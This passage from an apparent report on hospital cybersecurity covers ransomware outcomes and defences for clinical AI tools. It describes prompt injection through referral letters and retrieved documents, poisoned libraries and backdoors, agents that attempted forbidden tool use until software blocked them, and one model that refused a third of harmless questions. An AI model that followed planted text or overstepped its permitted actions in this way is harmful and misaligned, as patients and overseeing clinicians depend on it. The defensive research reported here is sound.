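AI can speed up the writing of fixes as well as attacks, so manufacturers may produce patches faster. It helps much less with the later steps, because a hospital with one CT scanner still has to stop using it to install a patch and then check that it works. Inquisitr quoted Karolis Kaciulis, an engineer at the security company Surfshark, as warning that "Patching that much, that quickly, makes systems less stable". Hospitals should therefore expect longer queues of patches and will have to decide which to install first.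 For the Java flaw, CISA advised starting with systems that face the internet.

In August 2026 the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit that writes standards for AI in health care, set up a cybersecurity work group of nearly 100 members from health systems, insurers and industry. The group meets every two weeks and plans to publish a risk assessment tool and playbooks for defensive and offensive security by the end of 2026 (Hughes, *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*, 2026). The coalition cited Anthropic's release of its Mythos and Fable models that spring as a reason for forming the group. It argues that such models make attacks faster and help criminals steal records on a large scale, but also help defenders find flaws and respond to incidents (PYMNTS, *Coalition for Health AI Mounts Effort Against Cyberattacks*, 2026).

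Shared guidance should help most in small hospitals that have nobody to write their own, but it can't supply a patch for a device the manufacturer no longer supports.

### Clinical AI tools as future legacy systems

Regulators define a legacy device as one that cannot be reasonably protected against current attacks, and a tool built on an LLM can reach that point within months. OpenAI's best model in mid-2026 resisted direct prompt injection far better than its best model of four months earlier. A hospital tool that stayed on the older model would have kept that model's weaknesses while attackers kept improving their methods.

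A frozen model also becomes outdated because it has not learned about drugs approved or guidelines changed after its training. Retrieval can supply newer documents, but it does not make the model better at ignoring text planted in them. A model that reads medical images may lose accuracy if a hospital replaces its scanner and the new images look different from the training images.

Alternatively, the vendor or model developer can keep updating the model, and many do this through an online service. The hospital then avoids most of the patching chain, but the model its doctors use may no longer be the one it tested. Newer models are usually better on average, but they can still be worse at a particular task. Even a change of settings can matter. In the MedMisBench tests, one Gemini model became easier to mislead when it reasoned for longer, which a hospital that had tested only the shorter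 setting would not have found.

Unannounced updates also make mistakes harder to investigate. If a summary leaves out a diagnosis in March and the vendor changes the model in April, staff who repeat the request in May are testing a different system. They could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the mistake never happened.

A hospital can reduce both problems by asking the vendor to announce each change, keep the old version available for a while and record which version wrote each answer. Before switching, staff can test the new version on a fixed set of the hospital's own cases, including some with planted text. This treats a model update like any other patch, but adds to the checks the same small team must do.

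## What ransomware has done to hospitals and patients

Hospitals have far more experience with ransomware than with manipulated AI, so ransomware attacks offer the best evidence of how hospitals fail and recover under cyberattack. Criminals typically spread quietly through the network before they encrypt files, and staff may then lose access to the EHR, scans and test results all at once.

From 2016 to 2021, nearly 75% of ransomware attacks on US hospitals disrupted care, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*. More recent counts are incomplete. The Health Management Academy searched news reports and announcements and found 65 cyberattacks since 2022 that had disrupted care, not all of which hospitals had reported to the federal government (Van Alstin, 2026, *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since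 2022*).

### A missing patch and an opened email

WannaCry, which struck the NHS on 12 May 2017, spread by itself between Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Most of the infected NHS computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but hospitals had not installed the fix. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, like many accounts, wrongly blames the unsupported Windows XP.

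The National Audit Office, which scrutinises British public spending, found that the attack disrupted 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services. Only 34 of them had infected computers, and many of the others had shut systems down as a precaution. The NHS cancelled almost 20,000 appointments. The attack cost it £92 million, mostly to restore systems.

The attack on the Health Service Executive, which runs Ireland's public health service, began on 18 March 2021, when an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet sent by email. The intruders moved through the network for eight weeks before they began encrypting files on 14 May. Antivirus software had flagged suspicious activity on the first infected computer in March, but the health service had set it to report threats without blocking them. To contain the attack, the health service switched off its entire national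 network, including systems the criminals had not reached.

The criminals handed over the decryption key six days later without being paid, but the health service still needed about four months to restore nearly all its systems. Unlocking the files did not remove the intruders' software or show which machines were safe to reconnect.

### Attacks on suppliers

Change Healthcare processes insurance claims and payments for much of the US health system. In February 2024 criminals used stolen login details to enter its remote-access system, which did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. They encrypted the company's computers nine days later. Pharmacies across the country could not check patients' insurance, and hospitals could not bill for care.

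In March 2024, after the ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals. It found that 94% had suffered financial damage and 74% had seen a direct effect on patient care, such as delayed approval for treatment. The association was lobbying for government help and had an interest in high figures, but even much lower ones would be remarkable for an attack on one company. A hospital could have lost its income even if its own security was perfect. Change Healthcare's owner paid a $22 million ransom and later estimated that the attack had exposed the data of about 190 million people.

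Synnovis runs blood tests for two large London hospital trusts, Guy's and St Thomas' and King's College Hospital, and for nearby family doctors. Ransomware disabled its systems on 3 June 2024. The hospitals' own computers still worked, but the two trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,700 planned procedures. Staff could not match blood as quickly as usual, so they used more type O, which suits most patients, and the national blood service appealed for donors.

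In June 2025 King's College Hospital confirmed that one of its patients had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result caused by the attack. The finding doesn't establish that the patient would have survived with a prompt result. Very few hospitals have publicly linked a particular death to a cyberattack.

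### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

On 26 October 2026, a phone alert told staff at the University of New Mexico's health system to turn off and unplug all desktop computers. The system runs the state's only top-level trauma centre and only children's hospital. It diverted ambulances for about two hours and suspended outpatient surgery for the rest of the day, according to *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* (Greig, 2026). It also cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026). Two days later, the university announced that all its facilities were fully working and that it had paid no ransom.

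The criminals, a new gang called BYOD, claimed to have compromised 36,000 machines, but officials replied that the attack had hit only the devices staff use, not the core servers (EMS1, *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances*, 2026). The gang had a reason to exaggerate and the university had a reason to play the attack down, but the quick recovery fits the university's account better. The gang also apologised and offered free decryption keys, claiming it had not known that the devices helped patients, but it still threatened to keep the stolen data (Greig, *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*, 2026). It is unclear whether the keys helped. Ireland's experience suggests that they would not have been enough if the core servers had also been encrypted.

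Other hospitals took longer to recover. University Hospitals in Cleveland disconnected its systems from the internet after detecting unusual activity on its servers (News 5 Cleveland, *University Hospitals confirms cybersecurity incident caused outage, some services still disrupted*, 2026). Patients got their online portal back on 7 November, almost two weeks after the hospital group confirmed the incident, but some information was late because staff were still reconciling the data (Gray, *University Hospitals says MyChart now accessible after cybersecurity incident*, 2026). More than five weeks after an attack in early September, Luminis Health in Maryland announced that its systems were back online (Boteler, *Luminis Health says systems are back online after cyberattack*, 2026).

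The attack that most seriously affected patient care was probably the one on the University Hospital of Guadeloupe, the largest hospital on a French Caribbean island of about 380,000 people. On 21 November staff lost their computers and telephones in an attack that encrypted the hospital's databases. *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that the hospital suspended radiotherapy over safety concerns, cancelled a day of chemotherapy and postponed surgery. Emergency care, dialysis and urgent heart procedures continued, with couriers carrying paper between departments. French investigators suspected ransomware, although the hospital had received no ransom demand. They were also examining whether the intruders had entered through an IT supplier that criminals had reportedly compromised months earlier.

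### Patients at neighbouring hospitals

An attack can also harm patients whose own hospital is working normally. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) compared 19,857 visits to two San Diego emergency departments that were not attacked, before, during and after ransomware struck a nearby health system on 1 May 2021. The system's four hospitals handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients, and the disruption lasted four weeks.

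| Measure at the two unaffected departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of attack | Four weeks after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Median time in the department before admission to a ward | 614 minutes | 822 minutes | 680 minutes |
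| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

The article labels the ambulance and walk-out figures as averages, but they must be four-week totals, because departments with 218 visits a day can't receive 1,741 ambulances a day.

Confirmed strokes more than doubled, but the median time from arrival to a brain scan barely changed (19 minutes before the attack and 18 during it). The departments seem to have protected their most urgent patients while others waited longer or left without being seen. Dameff and colleagues did not measure deaths and found no significant change in repeat visits or readmissions.

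The study has no comparison group of hospitals in another region, so it cannot separate the attack's effects from other changes that spring. Visits were still about 10% higher after the attack than before it. Some of that could be a lasting effect of the disruption, but emergency departments were also getting busier as the pandemic eased. If visits had risen steadily over the 12 weeks, about 229 a day would have been normal in the middle period, and the attack would have added about 22 a day, an increase of 10% rather than the published 15%. A steady rise cannot explain why ambulance arrivals and waiting times fell back sharply once the attacked hospitals recovered.

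In November 2026, a server outage led Monadnock Community Hospital, a 25-bed hospital in New Hampshire, to divert ambulances. The diversion brought more patients to a hospital in nearby Keene, which asked ambulance crews to go elsewhere when they could. *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (Topping, 2026) reports that the hospital neither confirmed nor ruled out a cyberattack.

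### Deaths among patients already in hospital

The strongest study of patient outcomes is *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which linked a database of ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the US government insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over. According to its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%.

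In an earlier working paper that explains the method in detail, the same team, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, identified 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They focused on patients already admitted when an attack began, because the attack could not have affected who those patients were. A hospital under attack turns some patients away, so its new patients may be more or less ill than usual.

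These patients still differ from earlier ones, because people in hospital on a given day are sicker on average than people who have already gone home. A simple comparison would therefore show more deaths even without an attack. To account for this, the researchers measured the difference in deaths at attacked hospitals and at comparison hospitals on the same dates, and treated the extra difference at attacked hospitals as the effect of the attack. They did this once with comparison hospitals elsewhere in the same state and once with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later.

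The death rate rose by 0.77 percentage points in the first comparison, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the second, it rose by 1.2 points from a base of about 3.3%, or 12 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients. The rise was larger, at 1.28 to 1.87 points, in the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care, which supports the idea that the disruption caused the extra deaths. For Black patients the rise was about 2.2 points.

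Two results are reasons for caution. Deaths within 30 days of discharge did not rise, either because that measure varies too much to show an increase of this size or because some patients who would have died soon after discharge died in hospital instead. Deaths at neighbouring hospitals did not rise either, so the crowding in San Diego may have delayed care more often than it caused deaths.

Researchers can't randomly assign ransomware to hospitals, but the timing of attacks is close to random. Attacked hospitals were larger and less rural than others, but nothing the study measured predicted when an attack would happen, and death rates did not differ in the weeks before it. This lets the study estimate the average effect of an attack on older patients with this kind of insurance. It can't identify which patients died because of an attack, and the average includes both attacks that shut down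 hospitals and attacks that barely disrupted them. An unreported attack at a comparison hospital would make the estimated effect too small.

SecureWorld (2024) reported an estimate that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The estimate excludes patients without Medicare, but some of those it includes might have died within weeks anyway.

Dameff and colleagues cite an analysis that found no change in deaths at NHS hospitals during the week of the WannaCry attack. A security researcher stopped the malware from spreading in less than a day, and the hospitals recovered fairly quickly, so the finding doesn't contradict the American results for longer disruptions.

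### One supplier, many hospitals

Neither outcome study measured the effect of AI tools, so any lesson for them is an inference. The clearest lesson is about dependence on suppliers. The attacks on Change Healthcare and Synnovis disrupted hospitals that were not at fault. AI creates the same kind of dependence because many hospitals buy the same tool, and tools from different vendors may run on the same developer's model. A hospital with a scribe from one company and a summariser from another could lose both when a single model service fails.

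Losing clinical AI tools would usually matter less than losing a blood laboratory, because a doctor can write a note without an AI scribe. Data poisoning is more worrying because a corrupted model would spread its faults to every hospital using it without causing an outage.

Concentration also has an advantage, because one vendor can repair a fault for many customers at once, as BeyondTrust did for the cloud users of its remote-access software. A hospital that ran its own model to avoid depending on a supplier would have to find and fix the model's weaknesses itself. It makes more sense for hospitals to ask vendors which model developers they depend on, and to avoid relying on one developer for both a tool and its backup.

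### Working without the computers

Ransomware has revealed dependencies that hospitals had overlooked. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* describes an attack on a hospital in Dax, France, that left staff unable to verify which surgical instruments were sterile, so they cancelled operations. The same review collected social media posts in which staff described failures of laboratory fridges, door locks and bed-monitoring systems. Planners can use these posts to decide what to check, though not to estimate how common each problem is.

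Some hospitals rehearse for ransomware attacks. Children's National Hospital in Washington has a "Code Dark" procedure that begins with staff disconnecting their workstations. *Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals* describes a simulated ransomware attack that a German university hospital ran for its crisis managers. As far as the researchers knew, it was the first such exercise at a large German hospital. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* reports that admissions fell by 14.7% at rural hospitals and 16.9% at urban ones in the first week. In October 2026 the White House announced Project Lifeline 250, a six-month pilot meant to supply rural hospitals with backup equipment after an attack.

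None of the outcome studies compared hospitals with good downtime plans to hospitals without them. The case for planning rests on individual attacks and common sense, which seems enough given how many hospitals have had to go back to working on paper.

A plan for AI tools needs a way to switch off one tool while everything else keeps running, which a general downtime plan may lack. The University of New Mexico told staff to unplug every desktop, a disruptive step that made sense when the intruders could have been on any of them. A hospital that suspected its summariser could turn off just that tool and have doctors read the original letters. Since that is much less disruptive than closing clinics, managers could act on weaker evidence. But doctors would need time to read the letters, so a hospital that had cut staff or shortened appointments because of the tool might find it very hard to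 turn off.

### Ordinary ways in

WannaCry exploited a flaw that already had a fix, the attack on Ireland began with an email attachment, and the attack on Change Healthcare began with a stolen login. McGlave and colleagues report that attackers typically get in through deceptive emails and known flaws in widely used software. A hospital that installs patches quickly, requires a second proof of identity and trains staff to report suspicious emails will stop many attackers, whatever their aim.

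This lesson applies best to attacks on AI that require access to a system. Someone who wants to corrupt a hospital's fine-tuning data, edit its document library or alter scans on the network must usually get in first, or already work there. The suspected China-linked attack on a university's image-labelling server in 2026 did start with a software flaw, though no patch for it existed yet.

Prompt injection can avoid all these barriers because it can arrive in a referral letter, through a channel the hospital itself set up. Good basic security is still worth having for AI tools, but even if it were perfect, an attacker could manipulate them with instructions written into such a letter.

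### Where the comparison breaks down

Ransomware criminals may hide for weeks, as they did in Ireland, but they eventually have to reveal the attack to collect a ransom. Someone who manipulates an AI tool to favour a drug or harm a patient benefits from staying hidden for as long as possible.

During downtime, staff know that information is missing, so they can phone the laboratory, repeat a test or ask patients to bring their own records, as the Guadeloupe hospital did. A doctor reading a manipulated summary has no reason to take these precautions.

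The biggest difference is in recovery. After a ransomware attack, engineers look for a backup from before the intrusion, check it for malicious software and restore it. This can take months, but the goal is clear, and staff can see when the records are available again. They then still have to add the notes made on paper during the outage.

Suppose a hospital's summariser handles 300 letters each working day, and staff discover a false dosing rule in its document library after 100 working days. Deleting the rule takes a minute and protects future patients, but it doesn't correct the 30,000 summaries already written. A log of the sources used in each summary would narrow the search to those that drew on the false rule. A clinician would still have to compare each of those with the patient's chart and find out whether anyone had changed a treatment because of it. Without a log, the hospital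 would have to review all 30,000 summaries or guess which ones were affected.

Restoring the EHR from a backup would not solve this. Doctors may have copied the wrong dose into their notes, so a recent backup could contain the mistake. Restoring a backup from before the false rule appeared would also remove five months of genuine test results and diagnoses. Returning to an older version of the model might not help either, because the fault was in the library. If the fault were instead a backdoor from the original training, the older version might contain it as well.

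Slow manipulation of a clinical AI tool would also be harder to study than ransomware. Neprash and colleagues could measure deaths because every attack had a date of discovery, which let them compare patients before and after it. If a manipulation had no known start, researchers couldn't make that comparison, and any extra deaths would be hidden in the hospital's usual number of deaths.

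## Which defences work, and how well

A manipulated AI tool can go unnoticed for months, so a hospital has good reason to block bad input early and limit the damage from any that gets through. Goh and colleagues propose four layers of protection for an LLM in clinical use. Software checks who is making a request and how often, screens the text for signs of attack, and restricts the actions the model can take. A clinician then approves anything with serious consequences, such as a change to the record. Goh and colleagues present this as a concept that still needs validation in real health care settings. Other researchers have tested parts of it, mostly in simulations.

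### Identity checks and rate limits

An identity check keeps unauthorised people from using the tool. A rate limit caps the number of requests, which stops a flood of them from slowing the tool down for everyone. Goh and colleagues suggest a limit for each network address, but hundreds of hospital staff may share one address, so a limit for each account would probably work better.

Login checks and rate limits don't stop malicious text that arrives in a document. A doctor who opens a forged referral letter has logged in properly and made one ordinary request. Rate limits also do little against an attacker who needs only a few attempts, because a few requests look like normal use. When Sakib and colleagues let a simulated attacker revise its text up to five times, it succeeded in 54–84% of cases against undefended systems.

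People with legitimate accounts can attack too. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, tested an application that writes hospital reports, using invented patient records and five small commercial models. In the original design, a logged-in user could alter the material the software was about to give the model, and 59 of 100 such attacks succeeded. Kearns's redesign prevents this kind of alteration by assembling the material on the server from stored records. The original also reused one conversation for all its users, so a request from one person could bring up another patient's report even if the system had checked that person's identity.

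### Screening what the model reads

Goh and colleagues recommend screening everything the model reads, including imported notes and web pages. The screen can be a program that compares text with known attacks or a second model that flags or removes suspicious passages. Developers can also warn the main model about planted text or train it to resist attacks.

Sakib and colleagues compared seven existing defences against eight types of attack on 591 medical exam questions. The table shows how often an attack changed a correct answer to the attacker's choice when a model worked alone, and Llama's accuracy without an attack.

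| Defence | Attack success, Qwen3.8 27B | Attack success, Llama 3.3 70B | Llama's accuracy without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.7% | 52.2% | 83.2% |
| Warning in the instructions | 20.1% | 51.0% | 83.6% |
| Task repeated after the record | 23.6% | 52.6% | 83.6% |
| Markers around the record | 30.3% | 53.6% | 83.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 (detector) | 18.3% | 27.5% | 83.2% |
| DataSentinel (detector) | 18.7% | 29.0% | 83.2% |
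| PromptArmor (removes suspicious text) | 14.3% | 17.7% | 83.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign (Llama trained to resist) | Not applicable | 48.9% | 76.5% |
| Sakib and colleagues' own check | 4.1% | 5.6% | 82.9% |

Changes to the prompt barely helped Llama. The two detectors did better, but a record they flag gets no answer, which is awkward in a clinic. Meta-SecAlign did little to stop attacks and made the model worse at ordinary questions. The drop was larger when several copies of the model discussed a case, with accuracy falling from 81.4% to 61.9%.

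Most of these defences look for instructions to the model. PromptArmor, the best of the seven, flagged none of the planted texts from the MedMisBench and MPIB benchmarks, because those texts contain arguments for a wrong answer, not instructions to give one.

Sakib and colleagues' check ignores the question of who wrote a sentence and asks whether the patient's findings support it. It works in four steps:

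1. A small model separates the findings in the record, such as symptoms and test results, from the clinical judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
2. A larger model asks whether any of those judgments supports the answer that the system has given. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise the larger model compares each judgment with the findings alone, without seeing the system's answer.
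4. Software deletes the judgments that fail, and the system answers again.

Separating the findings prevents a planted claim from serving as evidence for itself. One type of attack succeeded in 33–40% of cases without this step and 10% with it. The full check reduced attack success to between 4% and 7% across single models and groups of models, and lowered accuracy on untouched questions by no more than 0.4 points. On the retrieved documents in MPIB, it reduced the number of harmful answers given by one group of models from 154 to 82 out of 582. The check costs about $2 per 1,000 records.

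The check can also delete true statements that the checking model cannot confirm. When Sakib and colleagues added a correct expert note to the exam questions, accuracy in one system rose from 89% to 98%, but the check reduced it to 93%. On the hardest questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the check reduced it to 52%. A hospital could therefore lose a specialist's advice in difficult cases, where it is most valuable. The persistent attacker described above still succeeded in 27–35% of cases. The check also does not test the findings themselves, so it would not catch a false blood result. Sakib and colleagues used exam questions, and real records are longer and messier.

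Lee and colleagues tested four simpler defences on MPIB's 13 models: firmer standing instructions, a small model that rewrites the user's message, a small model that cleans retrieved documents, and both small models together. The table shows how often four of the 13 models gave seriously harmful answers and how often they refused harmless questions. The first figure in each pair is the result without a defence.

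| Model | Direct attacks, with message filter | Attacks in retrieved documents, with combined filter | Harmless questions refused, with combined filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 68.7% / 53.7% | 1.6% / 4.7% | 1.9% / 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.6% / 68.7% | 37.5% / 34.4% | 7.1% / 5.4% |
| MedGemma 27B | 67.2% / 64.2% | 26.6% / 9.4% | 2.3% / 4.5% |
| Meditron 70B | 94.0% / 89.6% | 53.1% / 37.5% | 16.0% / 33.6% |

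The message filter reduced serious harm from direct attacks on all 13 models, by between 3 and 18 percentage points, but no model's rate of serious harm from these attacks fell below 50.7% with any defence. Firmer instructions lowered the rate for seven models and raised it for six. They seemed to help Qwen-2.5 72B with retrieved documents, where harm fell from 7.8% to 1.6%, but that is a drop from five harmful answers to one out of 64. The scoring also counts unreadable verdicts as harmful, so small differences mean little.

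With the combined filter, Meditron refused a third of harmless questions, and doctors would probably stop using a tool that did so. Lee and colleagues describe their filters as diagnostic aids that are unfit for use as finished products, so these results are a poor guide to how well the best commercial filters work. But the same filter helped one model and hurt another, so a hospital has to test a defence with the particular model it will protect.

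### An illustration of false alarms

Suppose a hospital imports 20,000 documents a day, two of them malicious, and uses a screen that catches 90% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. These numbers are invented. On an average day the screen catches 1.8 malicious documents and flags about 200 clean ones. Fewer than one alert in 100 is real, and a malicious document still gets through about every five days.

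Someone has to check those 200 alerts. *For the record*, a review of speech-based documentation tools, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. If checking a flagged letter took as long, the alerts would take 15 hours a day, or almost three full-time posts to cover a seven-day week. At one minute each, they would still take more than three hours a day. Reviewers would see about 110 harmless letters for each real attack, which would make it hard to stay alert.

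The number of malicious documents is unknown and probably far below two a day. If one arrived each month, the same screen would usually catch it but would also raise about 6,000 false alarms in that time.

A hospital can make the screen less sensitive, but it will then usually miss more attacks. It may be cheaper to withhold a flagged letter from the AI tool and show the doctor the original, with a clear notice that the summary leaves it out. Doctors across the hospital would then read 200 letters a day between them without AI summaries, and no separate team would be needed. Sakib and colleagues' check also needs no reviewer. It intervened in about 1% of untouched records, the same rate as in the illustration, but changed only 0.2% of correct answers.

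Showing that a false alarm rate is very low requires a large test. Kearns's screen rejected no legitimate requests in 400 reports, but its true false alarm rate could still be about 0.75%, which would mean 150 false alarms a day in this hospital.

### Limits on what the tool can do

The principle of least privilege is that each user or program should have only the access its task requires. A summariser, for example, needs to read a chart but not to order drugs. Goh and colleagues recommend a gate that checks every action the model requests against a list of permitted ones before the request reaches another system.

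Access controls have to sit outside the model. *Permit* (2026) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose access rules existed only as text in its instructions. Under attack, it leaked restricted information from medical records 14% of the time. *Permit* proposes a control inside the model, but an access list in ordinary software is easier to verify.

Kearns's redesign comes closest to a full test of this idea in a medical application. It replaced one agent that could use every tool with several agents, each given only the data and tools for its part of the report. Software blocked any other tool. Kearns planted text in the free-text fields of the patient's record and in retrieved documents, and ran the same 200 attacks against both designs.

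| What the attack tried to do | Succeeded against the original | Succeeded against the redesign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change the diagnosis, through the record | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Change the diagnosis, through a retrieved document | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Reveal patient data or hidden instructions | 9 of 70 | 3 of 70 |
| Make the agent use a tool it should not | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Replace the report with other text | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

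Attacks that went beyond writing the report almost stopped working. Seven tool attacks had succeeded against the original version. In six of them, the models still attempted the forbidden action, but the software blocked it. None of the three remaining leaks contained a patient's record.

Of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesign, 32 changed the diagnosis. An agent that writes reports needs permission to state a diagnosis, so restricting its access can't stop it from stating a wrong one. Kearns suggests that text planted in retrieved documents had less effect than text planted in the record because another agent condensed the documents first, while the record went straight to the agent writing the report, but the logs don't show whether this is right.

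Something outside the model also has to check the content, much as Doctronic's fixed drug list limits what its system can renew. Kearns proposes that ordinary software insert test results into the report after the model finishes, then flag any sentence that disagrees with them. Nobody has tested this in the application. It would suit laboratory values and scores, but a patient's account of weight loss has no separate result to check it against.

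The redesign also raised the accuracy of reports from 72.5% to 86.5%. A report counted as accurate if the system used the right tools, filled every mandatory field, invented nothing and represented the Covid-19 test results correctly. Failed runs fell from 24 to 7 out of 400. The typical report took between 5 and 72 seconds longer, depending on the model and type of report. A one-minute delay may be acceptable for a discharge report but not in an emergency. Cost rose by no more than 20% for four models, but by 51% for Covid-19 reports from the smallest model.

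The redesign stopped 43 attacks that had worked before, but Kearns could not attribute 31 of them to any one control. The screen accounts for at most six of the 43 and the list of allowed tools for another six. Kearns wrote and scored the attacks alone, ran each one once per model and grouped them by goal after seeing the results. The original design was also an easy target, so a hospital with a better starting point should see a smaller improvement.

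### Human approval

Goh and colleagues call human approval the most critical layer. In their example, an assistant prepares changes to a patient's drugs at discharge, but the record changes only after a clinician approves them. This stops an agent from acting without anyone's knowledge, but it stops a harmful action only if the clinician notices that something is wrong. Several experiments have measured how often clinicians do, using ordinary AI mistakes or errors that researchers inserted.

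PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each faulty draft. The average physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician caught all four. 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

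Training does not remove automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite evidence against it. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. All could consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six invented cases. For half the physicians, every suggestion was correct, and for the other half, the suggestions for three cases contained serious errors. Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% with the correct suggestions and 73.3% with the flawed ones, a 14-point difference after adjustment. Only half the cases contained errors, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.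 All the participants had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

Experience partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI output. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A real product should be wrong much less often, but doctors might then trust it even more.

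Vendors often add links to sources so that doctors can verify an answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how 46 dermatology physicians used such links. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI helped physicians correct 110 wrong answers but also led them to abandon 23 right ones.

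In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right and the AI was wrong. Physicians who thought that none of the cited sources supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought that a source did support it kept their own answer in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the physicians' doubts about an answer may have influenced how they rated its sources. But showing sources seems worthwhile, since physicians usually rejected a wrong answer when they saw no support for it. This protection would disappear if someone had altered the document library to support the wrong answer. The physicians had also written down their own answer first, so showing sources may help less when a specialist starts from an AI summary.

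Other evidence is more favourable to human review. *For the record* reports that review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who has just dictated a note remembers what it should contain, while a doctor reading a summary of unfamiliar letters has little to compare it with. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This is good evidence that the physicians were not simply copying, but the comparison did not measure whether they caught wrong advice. *From authoring to editing* finds that published studies of ambient scribes have measured time and workload, but not whether clinicians catch errors or even carry out the review.

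Careful review also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors, and warns that correcting a poor draft can use up the time AI was meant to save. Hospitals therefore have a reason to require approval only for a few important actions, as Goh and colleagues suggest, so that clinicians can review each one properly.

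Goh and colleagues intend the layers to be independent, so that if one fails the others still work, but the experiments suggest that they are only partly independent. If a screen missed 10% of attacks and reviewers missed two thirds of those, about 7% of attacks would get past both, provided their mistakes were unrelated. A false claim that reads like a colleague's note is hard for a screen, a model and a doctor to detect, so the true figure for that kind of attack would be much higher.

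### Finding an attack afterwards

Some attacks will get through, and the hospital then depends on its logs. Goh and colleagues recommend audit logs, alerts for unusual patterns of use, and a record of every blocked request. For an AI tool, a useful log contains the exact text the model received, the documents it retrieved, its version and settings, its answer, and the name of whoever approved the result. Because the log contains patient data, it needs the same protection as the patient record.

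Blocked requests deserve particular attention because they can reveal a failed attack. In Kearns's experiment, a summariser that suddenly tried to use a forbidden tool would have led investigators to the document containing the planted text. Kearns could not explain most of the improvement, partly because one control, which checked each agent's output before passing it on, kept no record of its decisions.

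Version records should cover the standing instructions, the list of tools and the document library as well as the model, because a change to any of these can alter the answers just as much. Kearns's platform keeps a separate history of each agent's instructions, tools and model, which makes it easier to find out what changed, although Kearns did not measure the benefit.

Comparing outputs over time can reveal a manipulation that no single reader would notice. A hospital can run the same invented cases through the tool every week and investigate any change. It can also count how often terms such as drug names appear in real answers. In Hauke and colleagues' experiment, each recommendation of the planted blood-pressure drug could look reasonable, but a weekly count would have shown a jump. The method works best against poisoned libraries and models, which affect many patients. It would miss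 an attack on one person, and it could raise a false alarm when a new guideline changes the tool's recommendations. None of the three defence studies tested this monitoring.

A hospital also needs someone on duty at all hours with the authority and the technical means to turn off a tool they suspect has been manipulated. Partial shutdown is often enough. Staff can remove an agent's permission to write to the record, so that it only drafts, or disconnect a suspect library, so that the model keeps running with less information. Turning off an agent should also cancel its queued orders and messages, which could otherwise still go out. Before anyone deletes the suspect document or updates the model, the hospital should save copies of the document, the library and the logs so that investigators can trace which patients were affected.

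## How US device rules treat security and AI

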